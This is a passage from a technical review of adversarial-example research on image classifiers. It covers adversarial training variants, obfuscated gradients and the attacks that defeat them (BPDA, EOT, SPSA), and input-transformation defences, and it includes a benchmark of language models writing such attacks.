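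| One step, computed on Inception v4 and transferred | 36.3% |
| Two steps, using the network's own gradient | 58.3% |
| A random step, then one gradient step | 64.8% |

A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, including ignoring the network's weights and computing the perturbation on a downloaded copy of Inception v4. The network's error under the best white-box attack must therefore be at least the 36.3% caused by this transferred attack. The error is only 26.6% when the attack uses the network's own gradient because that gradient is misleading. On an ordinary Inception v3, the white-box attack causes more error, as expected, with 69.6% from the network's own gradient and 43.8% from the transferred attack.

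Perturbations computed on the adversarially trained Inception v3 were weaker against other networks. They caused 31.1% error on Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for those computed on the ordinary Inception v3. This suggests that the adversarially trained network had not simply become good at recognising single-step perturbations.

The random-step attack, called R+FGSM when it uses the correct label, begins by leaving the sharply curved region around the image:

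x′ = x + α · sign(z)

x″ = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇J(x′, y))

Here z is a vector of random normal values, and Tramèr and colleagues set α to half the budget. The version in the table subtracts the second step instead of adding it, to move towards the least likely label. Although the attack uses half its budget on a random step and computes only one gradient, it caused more errors than two gradient steps. Near the clean image, the network's gradient was thus a less effective direction than a random one. On the ordinary Inception v3, two gradient steps caused 86.3% error and this attack caused 80.0%.

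### Taking the perturbations from other networks

The degenerate minimum is possible because the same weights determine both the classification and the attack used in training. PGD training makes the attack harder to weaken but requires a lot of computation. In ensemble adversarial training, Tramèr and colleagues instead took some of the adversarial images from other, already trained networks whose weights stayed fixed.

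One version of Inception v3 was trained with two fixed networks, another Inception v3 and a 50-layer ResNet. A second version added Inception ResNet v2, a larger Google network. Inception ResNet v2 was itself trained with an Inception v3 and another Inception ResNet v2 as the fixed networks. In each batch, single-step adversarial versions replaced half the images. These were all computed on one network, chosen at random for each batch from the fixed networks and the network in training.

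The network in training cannot weaken a fixed network's perturbations, so it can lower its loss on images with those perturbations only by classifying them correctly. Ensemble adversarial training can also require less computation than ordinary single-step adversarial training, because the fixed networks' gradients can be computed once and stored, although Tramèr and colleagues did not do this.

They tested the resulting models with five kinds of attack, transferred from three networks that were not used in training. The last column gives the error under the most damaging of these attacks.

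| Network and training | Clean error | White-box, one step | Worst black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, single-step | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with 2 fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with 3 fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
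| Inception ResNet v2, single-step | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

For Inception ResNet v2, ensemble training cut the worst black-box error from 34.5% to 27.0%. On Inception v3, adding a third fixed network to generate training perturbations barely helped against transferred attacks, and white-box error rose because a smaller share of the perturbations came from the network being trained. Generating attacks on separate networks mattered more than the variety of attacks.

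Gradient masking also decreased. On the two ensemble-trained versions of Inception v3, the single-step attack reached 13% and 18% of the iterative attack's loss, up from 7%, and two gradient steps were again a stronger attack than a random step followed by one gradient step. But a more informative gradient does not make a network robust, and white-box multi-step attacks still succeeded. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) reported accuracy under the worst white-box attack of 1.3% for ensemble training and 0.7% for ordinary training.

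The black-box protection also depended on the attack. Tramèr and colleagues proved a bound on the error from future transfer attacks, provided these are not "much stronger" on average than the attacks used in training. Kannan and colleagues then lowered the ensemble-trained Inception v3's black-box accuracy from 66.6% to 47.1% by computing perturbations on a network trained on multi-step attacks. The resulting error of 52.9% is about the same as that of an ordinary Inception v3 under the earlier transfer attacks.

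### Cascade adversarial training

Na and colleagues also took perturbations from another network, but from one that had itself been adversarially trained. They had noticed that iterative examples transfer well between networks trained in the same way. One defended CIFAR-10 network kept 55.8% accuracy on iterative examples from an undefended network, but only 28.5% on those from a second defended network.

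Cascade training starts with a network that has already had single-step adversarial training. Iterative FGSM generates adversarial images against this network, and a second network trains on them along with single-step adversarial images generated against itself. Both networks start from the same initial weights, which makes the first network's images transfer better to the second. An extra loss term penalises the distance between the second network's internal features for a clean image and for its adversarial version.

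At a budget of 4 levels, Na and colleagues' defence raised accuracy under iterative FGSM from 9.2% to 42.5%, but that attack took only five steps. When they ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on 100 test images, only 15 needed a change of more than 4 levels to be misclassified. Athalye and colleagues list the defence at 15% accuracy for ε = 0.015. They could not lower this figure because, they say, Na and colleagues had already used a strong attack. They report over 70% accuracy for Mądry and colleagues' PGD training at the same budget.

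### Adversarial logit pairing

In March 2018, Kannan and colleagues reported what they described as the first PGD training on ImageNet. It took about six days on 53 machines with one graphics processor each. Trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, Inception v3 reached only 3.9% accuracy under white-box attack. They then added a penalty on the difference between the logits for each clean image x and its adversarial version x′:

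training loss + λ · the average over images of ‖Z(x) − Z(x′)‖₂²

Ordinary adversarial training requires only that the clean and adversarial versions of a cat photograph both get the label "cat". Logit pairing also pushes the network to give both versions the same score for every other class. Kannan and colleagues hoped that this would teach the network to rely on meaningful features, such as the position of the ears. They reported 27.9% accuracy against white-box attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 16 levels, but none of their attacks took more than 10 steps.

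Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) refuted the claim about four months later in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. Using the released code and a released ImageNet network, they found that raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy considerably. With up to 1,000 steps, the targeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.6% and produced its target label on 98.6% of images. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

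Engstrom and colleagues' plots showed that logit pairing sometimes made the loss surface bumpier around an image. Gradient search then took longer to find an adversarial example, but one still existed. They also pointed out two departures from Mądry and colleagues' objective. The loss included clean images, and the training attack aimed at particular wrong labels instead of maximising the loss on the right one. A network that resists being pushed towards one random label may still be easy to push towards another.

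Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but said their published figures came from different, unreleased networks. The refutation therefore covers only the released network, not the one behind the 27.9% figure. But that figure was measured with attacks of at most 10 steps, which is poor evidence because extra steps made a large difference to the released network.

### Multi-step training with more computation

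In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) got much better results from multi-step training on ImageNet. They used 30 PGD steps with a budget of 16 levels and trained only on adversarial images. Training on 128 GPUs took about 38 hours for a 101-layer ResNet and 52 hours for a 152-layer one.

They also added four denoising blocks to the network. A small change in pixel values can grow as it passes through the layers, until the network's internal feature maps show strong activity in irrelevant parts of the image. In its best form, a block replaces the feature xᵢ at each position i with a weighted average over all positions j:

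yᵢ = (1/C) · Σⱼ w(xᵢ, xⱼ) · xⱼ

The weight w is larger for similar features, and C makes the weights sum to 1. Activity that appears at one position without similar features elsewhere tends to average out. The block then passes the result through a small learned layer and adds it to the original features to preserve useful detail.

Under a 10-step PGD attack, the 152-layer network's accuracy was 52.5% without the denoising blocks and 55.7% with them. Denoising therefore accounted for only 3.2 points of the improvement over the 27.9% claimed for logit pairing, and the rest came from the training and the larger network. Under a 2,000-step attack, the network with denoising blocks still scored 42.6%. These attacks were targeted, with random target labels, so accuracy under untargeted attacks would probably be lower.

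### Making a single step work

Few groups had 128 graphics processors, so researchers looking for adversarial training that needed less compute returned to FGSM. "Free" adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation. It repeats this several times on the same batch and carries the perturbation over to the next one. On CIFAR-10 it reached about 46% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 8 levels. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reproduced this result with a wide residual network.

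This was puzzling, because the method takes full-size FGSM steps. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, suspected that it worked because each step began from a non-zero perturbation. They tried FGSM training with a random start:

δ = a random value between −ε and ε for each pixel value

δ ← Clip( δ + α · sign(∇J(x + δ, y)) )

Clip enforces the budget, as in PGD. The results below are for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8 levels, under a 50-step PGD attack with 10 restarts. All four runs used the same techniques to speed up training.

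| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from zero, step of 8 levels | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 min |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 10 levels | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 min |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 16 levels | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 min |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 min |

Wong and colleagues call the two failures catastrophic overfitting. A step of 8 levels from zero moves each value to exactly −8 or +8, and so does a step of 16 levels from any starting point after clipping. The network therefore trains only on changes at the edge of the budget. With a step of 10, a value that starts at −8 and moves up ends at +2, and on average three in eight values end strictly inside the budget. When Wong and colleagues stopped the zero-start run early, the network kept 38.86% accuracy under PGD, so it had been fairly robust before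 it collapsed.

Tramèr and colleagues had already tried training on MNIST with their own random-step attack. The network scored over 90% against that attack but only 18.0% against PGD. Their random step moves every value by half the budget. With a budget of 8 levels, each value can therefore only have changed by −8, 0 or +8 after the gradient step, so the training examples are much less varied than those from Wong and colleagues' method.

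In Wong and colleagues' results, PGD training scored 4.6 points higher than their fast method when both used the same speed-ups, but it took more than five times as long. They describe the fast method as no less effective than PGD training. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) notes that both free and fast training assume an L∞ budget. On ImageNet, the fast method reached 43% accuracy under PGD attack after 12 hours of training, compared with 50 hours for free training. The perturbation budget was 2 levels, an eighth of what Xie and colleagues used.

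## Obfuscated gradients and how attacks get around them

Single-step training accidentally gave Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet network a misleading gradient. Many other defences of the period were built in a way that made the gradient useless, because they rounded pixels, added randomness or ran a long clean-up procedure before classifying the image. Athalye and colleagues sorted these obfuscated gradients into three types and gave a way round each.

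### How a defence loses its gradient

A shattered gradient is one that is missing or wrong, usually because the defence includes a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding or JPEG compression. Numerical instability can have the same effect.

Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time. If a defence resizes every image by a random amount, for example, the attacker computes a gradient for one amount and the classifier then uses another.

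Vanishing and exploding gradients affect defences that run a network many times, feeding each output back in as the next input. To differentiate the loop, an attacker has to treat it as one very deep network and multiply the derivatives of all its layers. A hundred derivatives of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003 and a hundred of 1.1 to almost 14,000, and gradients that small or large are little help in choosing how to change the image.

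Obfuscating a classifier's gradients does not remove its adversarial examples. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that anyone can make a classifier non-differentiable by having it return only its top label instead of probabilities. This blocks the gradient without changing any of the classifier's predictions.

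### Backward pass differentiable approximation

Many defences pass the image through a preprocessor g and then through an ordinary classifier f, so the defended classifier is f(g(x)). The cleaned image has to resemble the original, which means that g(x) ≈ x. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs g normally when computing the output, but treats it as the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, when computing the gradient:

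∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(u), evaluated at u = g(x)

A toy classifier takes a single pixel with a value x between 0 and 1. It rounds x to the nearest tenth, subtracts 0.42, and outputs "light" if the result is positive and "dark" otherwise. A pixel of 0.40 scores −0.02, so its label is "dark". The attacker may change the pixel's value by up to 0.1.

Rounding has slope zero everywhere except at its jumps, where its slope is undefined. Moving the pixel from 0.40 to 0.401, for example, changes nothing, because both values round to 0.4. By the chain rule, the slope of the score is the slope of the subtraction times the slope of the rounding, 1 × 0 = 0, so a gradient attack that starts at 0.40 never moves. BPDA replaces the zero with the slope of the identity function, which gives 1 × 1 = 1, so the attack increases the pixel's value. With steps of 0.02, the pixel moves to 0.42 and 0.44, which still round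 to 0.4, and then to 0.46, which rounds to 0.5. The score is now +0.08, so the classifier outputs "light".

The attacker has to keep the real rounding in the forward pass. Without it, 0.44 would appear to score +0.02, and an attacker who stopped there would have a pixel that the real classifier still labels "dark". Athalye and colleagues found that replacing the hard-to-differentiate step in both the forward and backward passes was many times less effective against one defence and useless against another.

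BPDA also works on a layer inside the network if the attacker can find a smooth function that approximates it. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each pixel value into a row of 0s and 1s, and Athalye and colleagues replaced its abrupt jumps with ramps. Because the approximation makes each step slightly inaccurate, BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary gradient attack.

### Expectation over transformation

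Against a randomised defence, the attacker usually knows how the defence draws its random values but not which values it will draw. The perturbation therefore has to work on average. Expectation over transformation (EOT) uses the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇f(tᵢ(x))

Here t is the random transformation, and t₁ to tₙ are n draws of it.

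If the average gradient for a pixel is +1 and individual draws are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 3, a single draw has the right sign only 63% of the time. The average of 25 draws has a standard deviation of 0.6, so it has the right sign 95% of the time. Uesato and colleagues instead took one fresh draw at each step and relied on averaging over many steps.

In their strictest tests of two randomised defences, Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier misclassified the same image ten times out of ten. They combined EOT with BPDA to attack preprocessors that were both random and non-differentiable.

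### Reparameterisation

The third method suits defences whose preprocessor g runs an optimisation loop, for example to find the most similar image that a generative model can produce. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs g leaves alone:

x = h(z), with g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z

The attacker then searches over z and differentiates f(h(z)), which avoids differentiating through the loop. For example, suppose images have two pixels and a defence slowly moves each image to the nearest one in which both pixels are equal. The defence does not alter any image of the form h(z) = (z, z), so the attacker can search over the single number z.

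This works only if g performs as intended. Athalye and colleagues tried reparameterisation on Defense-GAN, which replaces each digit with a close match from a generative network. They found adversarial digits among the network's own outputs, and a perfect version of the defence would have left these unchanged. The real defence finds only an approximate match, and it altered the digits enough to make the attack fail. They used BPDA instead, which succeeded 45% of the time. They also used BPDA to break PixelDefend, the other defence with vanishing gradients, so the study's evidence for reparameterisation is more theoretical than practical.

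### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues also listed five results that suggest an attack is failing because of the gradient and not because the network is robust.

1. A one-step attack does more damage than an iterative one. With full access to the model, the iterative attack searches the same budget more thoroughly, so if it does worse it has probably got stuck.
2. A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one. The white-box attacker has all the same options and more.
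3. An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images. Without a limit, the attacker could swap in a photograph of something else, so accuracy should fall to zero.
4. Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks do not. Random changes are so inefficient that even 100,000 of them should not beat a useful gradient.
5. A larger budget does not increase the success rate. Every change allowed under the small budget is also allowed under the large one, and a much larger budget should bring many more successes.

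The last sign requires a reasonably strong attack, since FGSM gained little from larger budgets even on an undefended Inception v3.

Designers of later defences began to test for these signs. In *Defense Through Diverse Directions*, Bender, Li and colleagues (2020) used the second one. They treated high white-box accuracy with low black-box accuracy as strong evidence of obfuscation, and high white-box accuracy with fair black-box accuracy as evidence of both obfuscation and real robustness. But a transferred attack can also fail because the attacker's substitute model is too different from the defended one. Both accuracies are then high, and comparing them doesn't show whether the defence obfuscates gradients.

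Athalye and colleagues had warned that the list of five signs might not cover every case, and Popovic, Paudel and colleagues found a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022). Parametric noise injection adds random noise to a network's weights or internal values and learns the strength of the noise during adversarial training. According to its original paper, it shows none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues trained a 50-layer ResNet on 100 ImageNet classes with a budget of 4 levels. Adversarial training alone gave 50.9% accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack. Adding noise to the weights, with one learned strength per layer, apparently raised this to 60.6%. When the attack averaged gradients over 25 draws of the noise at each step, accuracy fell to 44.5%, below that of the network without noise.

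Popovic and colleagues tried 16 combinations of noise type, budget and network. In all 16, the noise improved accuracy under ordinary PGD and reduced it under PGD with EOT. It also raised clean accuracy, from 78.1% to 82.0% in the example above, so the noise seems to have traded some robustness for it. They relied on the original paper for the clean checklist result and reported no checks on their own networks, which slightly weakens the counterexample. It still shows that a defence can pass the published checks and owe its apparent gain to obfuscation. They recommended adding EOT attacks to the test but conceded that this would still miss some cases.

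### Nine defences from one conference

To find out how common the problem was, Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defence papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a large machine learning conference, that claimed robustness against a white-box attacker without proving it. They excluded ensemble adversarial training, which claimed only black-box robustness, and two defences that came with proofs.

They attacked each defence under the threat model in its own paper, so that a successful attack would contradict the paper's claims. For CIFAR-10 and MNIST they used the whole test set and counted any wrong label as a success. For ImageNet they used 1,000 random images and had to make the classifier assign a randomly chosen label.

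Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients:

| Defence | How it works | Gradient problem | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns pixel values into rows of 0s and 1s | Shattered | BPDA |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | Shattered, some also random | BPDA, EOT or both |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) | Flags images by their distances to other images inside the network | Shattered | High-confidence examples made without regard to the detector |
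| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off random parts of the network | Stochastic | EOT |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position | Stochastic | EOT |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards likelier pixel values | Vanishing | BPDA |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a generated match | Vanishing | BPDA |

The attacks broke the first six completely, leaving accuracy between 0% and 9%. Defense-GAN kept 55% accuracy, and Athalye and colleagues counted it as partly broken. These figures are for each defence by itself, although some papers had proposed combining their defence with adversarial training.

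The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients were Mądry and colleagues' PGD training and Na and colleagues' cascade training, and both papers' claims held up. Mądry and colleagues had already checked for all five warning signs in their own experiments.

Counting LID among the seven is slightly unfair, since its paper presented it as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defence. Nine papers from one conference are also weak evidence of the exact failure rate elsewhere. But these papers had passed peer review, and most had reported tests against iterative attacks, so such tests were clearly not enough.

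### Attacks that need no gradient

Uesato and colleagues reached similar conclusions at about the same time by a different route. They defined a model's obscurity to an attack as

obscurity = true worst-case loss − loss under that attack

Nobody can compute the first term exactly for a large network, but any stronger attack gives a lower bound on it, and therefore on the obscurity. If a defence has 75% accuracy under the attack in its paper and 10% under a stronger one, at least 65 percentage points of the claimed accuracy came from the weakness of the paper's attack.

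Their stronger attack was SPSA, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, a method from the 1990s that only needs the classifier's outputs. Let m(x) be the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit, so that m is negative when the classifier is wrong. Each step draws random vectors vᵢ whose entries are all +1 or −1, and computes

gᵢ = vᵢ · [ m(x + δvᵢ) − m(x − δvᵢ) ] / 2δ

x ← Π( x − α · the average of the gᵢ )

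Each vector changes all the pixels at once and requires two evaluations of the classifier. The estimate for any one pixel therefore includes noise from all the others, and averaging over many vectors reduces this noise.

SPSA can estimate a slope despite rounding because its test points are a finite distance δ from the input. In the one-pixel example with δ = 0.06, the test points 0.46 and 0.34 round to 0.5 and 0.3, which score +0.08 and −0.12. The estimated slope is 0.20/0.12 ≈ 1.7, which has the right sign. With δ = 0.01, both points would round to 0.4 and the estimate would be zero.

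SPSA reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to 10%, close to the 9% that Athalye and colleagues reached with BPDA. Because the two attacks work so differently, their similar results are unlikely to be artefacts of either method. Uesato and colleagues also broke three ImageNet defences, one with SPSA and two with ordinary gradient attacks that computed gradients through the whole defence instead of only the classifier behind it.

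By contrast, SPSA was weaker than PGD against Uesato and colleagues' PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, whose accuracy at a budget of 8 levels was 51% under SPSA and 47% under PGD. SPSA found an adversarial example that PGD had missed on only 0.2% of images. The researchers called this far from conclusive, but it is useful evidence that the network's robustness did not come only from a bad gradient, because an attack that ignores the gradient should do well against a network with no other protection.

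Later papers, including *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (2019), used SPSA to check their own defences. However, Uesato and colleagues described gradient-free methods as orders of magnitude less efficient than gradient attacks, so a failed SPSA attack may only mean that the attacker stopped too early.

### Adaptive evaluations that were not adaptive enough

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. The guidelines in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) required such attacks because researchers had tuned every existing attack and its default settings on older defences. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defence papers with an adaptive evaluation rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

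They then attacked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences. Almost all had been tested against adaptive attacks in their own papers, but the new attacks reduced the accuracy of every one below what its paper had claimed, in most cases to that of a baseline model. They contacted the designers of all thirteen, and all but one team replied and accepted that the attacks worked. They had chosen the defences to illustrate different ideas, not at random, but they reported results for every defence they chose.

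One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, was designed to obfuscate its gradients. In each layer it keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can alter which values it keeps and change the output abruptly.

The attacks needed no new technique, since BPDA, EOT and gradient-free attacks already existed. The original evaluations had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Other evaluations maximised a loss that did not track attack success, so even a perfect search could have ended on an image the classifier still labelled correctly. Several defences were combined with adversarial training but ended up less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training was too weak, such as a single-step attack.

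Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. A year later, *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presented a tool that builds attacks from components of earlier adaptive attacks. On 24 defences it did about as well as AutoAttack or better, and on 10 of them it found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples. This weakens the claim but doesn't refute it, because the tool recombines ideas that people had already come up with.

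### Language models as attackers

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can write such attacks. Carlini and colleagues note that researchers had already shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. The benchmark has 51 implementations of published defences, taken from research code, and 24 simplified ones from a Google self-study course. The language model receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and it may write and run programs. An attack succeeds if it reduces the classifier's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on unaltered images.

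The software around the model splits the job into four stages: running the defence, making it differentiable, attacking it with FGSM, and attacking it with a multi-step method. The table shows how many of the 51 research implementations each model got through in the March 2025 version of the paper.

| Model | Runs | Differentiable | FGSM | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
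| o1 | 18 | 14 | 9 | 3 |
| o3-mini | 14 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15 | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 22 | 13 | 11 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 20 of the 51 defences because it could not get them to run in the required form. When a defence's obfuscated gradients pointed in a useless direction, the model never found the fix. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, mostly because the models kept calling functions that version does not have.

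The figures are higher in the version published at a conference that July (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025). Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the simplified defences and 30% of the research ones, and several agents together broke 87% and 37%. All these models date from 2024 or 2025.

A perfect score on the research set is probably impossible. The set includes adversarially trained networks, such as one trained with TRADES that classifies 85.4% of clean images correctly. An attack on that network counts only if it reduces accuracy below 42.7%, and the best attack by any model in the March version left accuracy at 57.2%. Scores could also be inflated if the models saw published attacks on some of these defences during training. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because giving a model the relevant attack paper did not significantly improve its results.

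## Transforming the input and adding randomness

Most of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke with BPDA and EOT transform the image before classifying it or make part of the computation random. The designers expected that a perturbation fitted closely to one network and one image would not survive these changes. This worked against perturbations computed without regard to the defence, which were very fragile, but failed once the attacker took the defence into account when computing the perturbation.

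### Five ways to clean an image

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, tested five transformations on ImageNet. Three of them are simple:

- Cropping and rescaling takes 30 random crops of 90 × 90 pixels from a 224 × 224 image, enlarges each to full size and averages the network's predictions.
- Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value to one of 8 levels, which need 3 bits instead of the usual 8.
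- JPEG compression saves the image at quality 75 out of 100 and reopens it.

The fourth, total variation minimisation, discards about half of the pixel values at random and rebuilds the image from the rest. Let x be the input and X a random mask that is 1 where the defence keeps a value and 0 where it drops one. The rebuilt image z minimises

‖X ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z)

The symbol ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so the first term compares z with x only at the values the defence kept. TV(z) is the total variation, which adds up the Euclidean lengths of the differences between neighbouring rows and between neighbouring columns in each colour channel. Guo and colleagues' formula has 1 − X in place of X, which doesn't match their description of the mask. This makes no practical difference because they keep each value with probability 0.5, so X and 1 − X have the same distribution.

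They set λ to 0.03. Suppose a grey 224 × 224 image shows plain sky with a value of 0.50 everywhere, and an attacker adds a checkerboard of +0.03 and −0.03. If the checkerboard stays, the first term is 0 and the second is about 12.0. If the flat sky is restored, the first term is about 4.8 and the second is 0. The flat sky has the lower total, so the minimisation removes the checkerboard. A real edge is kept because removing it would increase the total. If the left half of the image is 0.25 and the right half 0.75, the edge adds only about 0.2 to the second term, while replacing the whole image with a uniform 0.50 would add about 40 to the first.

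Image quilting, the fifth transformation, replaces the image altogether:

1. Collect a million patches of 5 × 5 pixels at random from the ImageNet training images.
2. At each point of a grid over the input, find the K patches in the collection whose pixel values are closest to the input's.
3. Pick one of the K at random.
4. Where neighbouring patches overlap, join them along the cut that leaves the least visible seam.

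Every pixel in the result comes from a photograph that the attacker did not alter. Guo and colleagues used K = 1 in their first experiments, which makes the choice of patch deterministic, and K = 10 in later ones.

### Results against an unaware attacker

In Guo and colleagues' main setting, which they call "gray-box", the attacker has the network's architecture and weights but does not know about the defence. The researchers generated perturbations with FGSM, iterative FGSM, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, and measured the size of each as its L2 norm divided by the image's L2 norm.

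The transformations were first applied only at test time, to a 50-layer ResNet trained on ordinary images. The network scored 76% on clean images. On adversarial images, averaging over crops gave 40% to 60% accuracy, while total variation minimisation and quilting gave 30% to 40%. Cropping may have done better partly because the network had seen random crops in training but none of the other transformations.

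Retraining the network on transformed images helped a lot, and quilting then withstood 80% to 90% of attacks computed on the original network. Accuracy was lower when the attacker computed the perturbations on the retrained networks instead, still without the transformation. The table gives results for perturbations of about 6% of the image's length, with ensemble adversarial training for comparison.

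| Attack | Cropping | Total variation | Quilting | Ensemble training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 66.3% | 69.7% | 80.3% |
| FGSM | 49.5% | 31.4% | 39.6% | 69.2% |
| Iterative FGSM | 43.9% | 41.0% | 33.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepFool | 44.9% | 44.7% | 34.5% | 1.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 41.1% | 48.4% | 30.5% | 22.2% |

The transformations look far better against the three iterative attacks, but the comparison is unequal because the attacker had access to all of the ensemble-trained defence and only part of the transformation defences. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that this favoured the transformations.

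They also appealed to Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows how it works. They argued that defences built around a particular kind of attack violate this principle, since an attacker can switch to another kind. But their experiments hid the transformation from the attacker. They expected total variation minimisation and quilting to withstand an attacker who knew about them, because both are random and hard to differentiate, but they left attacks designed for these defences to future work.

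### Why the cleaned image still carries the attack

Athalye and colleagues supplied those attacks, using expectation over transformation (EOT) against cropping, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) with the identity function against bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression, and both methods together against total variation minimisation and quilting. The strongest defence had achieved over 60% accuracy at the smallest budget Guo and colleagues had considered, a perturbation with an L2 norm 1% of the image's. The new attack reduced this accuracy to 0% and made the classifier output the attacker's chosen label every time.

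These defences wrongly assumed that an attacker needs the exact gradient of the transformation. Bit-depth reduction shows why a rough approximation is enough. Eight evenly spaced levels lie about 36 apart on the 0–255 scale. If an attacker raises every pixel value by 8, roughly four in five values round to the same level as before, and the rest jump by about 36. Rounding concentrates the change in fewer pixels, but the average rise is still 8. The attacker can therefore approximate rounding with the identity function, which gives the correct average change even though it is wrong for nearly every individual pixel.

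Quilting is less tidy, but the attacker's influence survives there too. The patches are clean, yet the input determines which patches the defence picks.

Xiao and Zheng (2019), in *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure*, attributed these failures to the cleaned image being too similar to the input, and concluded that a transformation should move the image far from the input. Their defence runs an attack on a second, fixed network, which can change each pixel value by up to 0.2, and passes the altered image to a classifier trained on such images. When the second network was untrained, the alterations nearly cancelled out when averaged over many random starts, and BPDA with the identity function cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 30.6%. When the second network was adversarially trained, the averaged image was much further from the input, and accuracy under the same attack was 80.5%.

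This supports their explanation of the earlier failures better than it supports their defence. The attack that reduced accuracy most, to 78.1%, was a black-box attack transferred from an independently trained network. It reduced accuracy more than their white-box BPDA attacks did, which is one of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs. The 78.1% is also higher than the 72% that Huang and colleagues reported for their best CIFAR-10 network in 2026, and it comes only from the designers' own tests.

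### Random resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, kept the picture almost intact but randomly varied its size and position. Their defence resizes a 299 × 299 image to a random size from 299 to 330 pixels a side, then places it at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame and fills the rest with black pixels. An image of 299 pixels a side fits in 33 × 33 = 1,089 positions and one of 330 fits in 4. Across all sizes, this gives 12,528 possible combinations of size and position.

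The method needs no retraining and reduces accuracy only slightly. With the random layers, Inception v3 still correctly classified 97.3% of 5,000 images that all the test networks had classified correctly. On Carlini-Wagner examples computed against the plain network, its accuracy was 0% without the random layers and 96.9% with them. A fixed resize by one pixel also had a large effect. Inception v3 had 2.6% accuracy on Carlini-Wagner examples computed at 330 × 330 pixels, and 97.8% after Xie and colleagues enlarged them to 331 × 331.

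In Xie and colleagues' strongest test, the attacker knew about the random layers and computed one perturbation to work on 21 fixed patterns at once. On Inception v3, the defence kept 81.3% accuracy under DeepFool, 62.9% under Carlini-Wagner and 32.8% under FGSM with a budget of 10 levels. FGSM, the single-step attack, therefore did the most damage. This resembles another of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs, although the budgets were not equal. A slight shift of the image can easily undo DeepFool's minimal change, while FGSM always uses its full budget. Xie and colleagues did not try an iterative attack that also uses its full budget, such as PGD.

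They dismissed an attack on all 12,528 patterns as "computationally impossible", but an attacker does not have to try them all. A perturbation that works on average over random samples of the patterns will usually work on the rest too. The 21 fixed patterns used in the earlier attack were a poor sample, and Athalye and colleagues found that the attack had overfitted to them. Their EOT attack, which optimised over the whole distribution with a budget of 0.031, reduced Inception v3's accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%, even by their strict ten-out-of-ten standard.

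The defence did well in a 2017 contest in which attackers could not tailor their perturbations to it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that it took second place in the defence track when combined with an adversarially trained network.

### Pixel deflection

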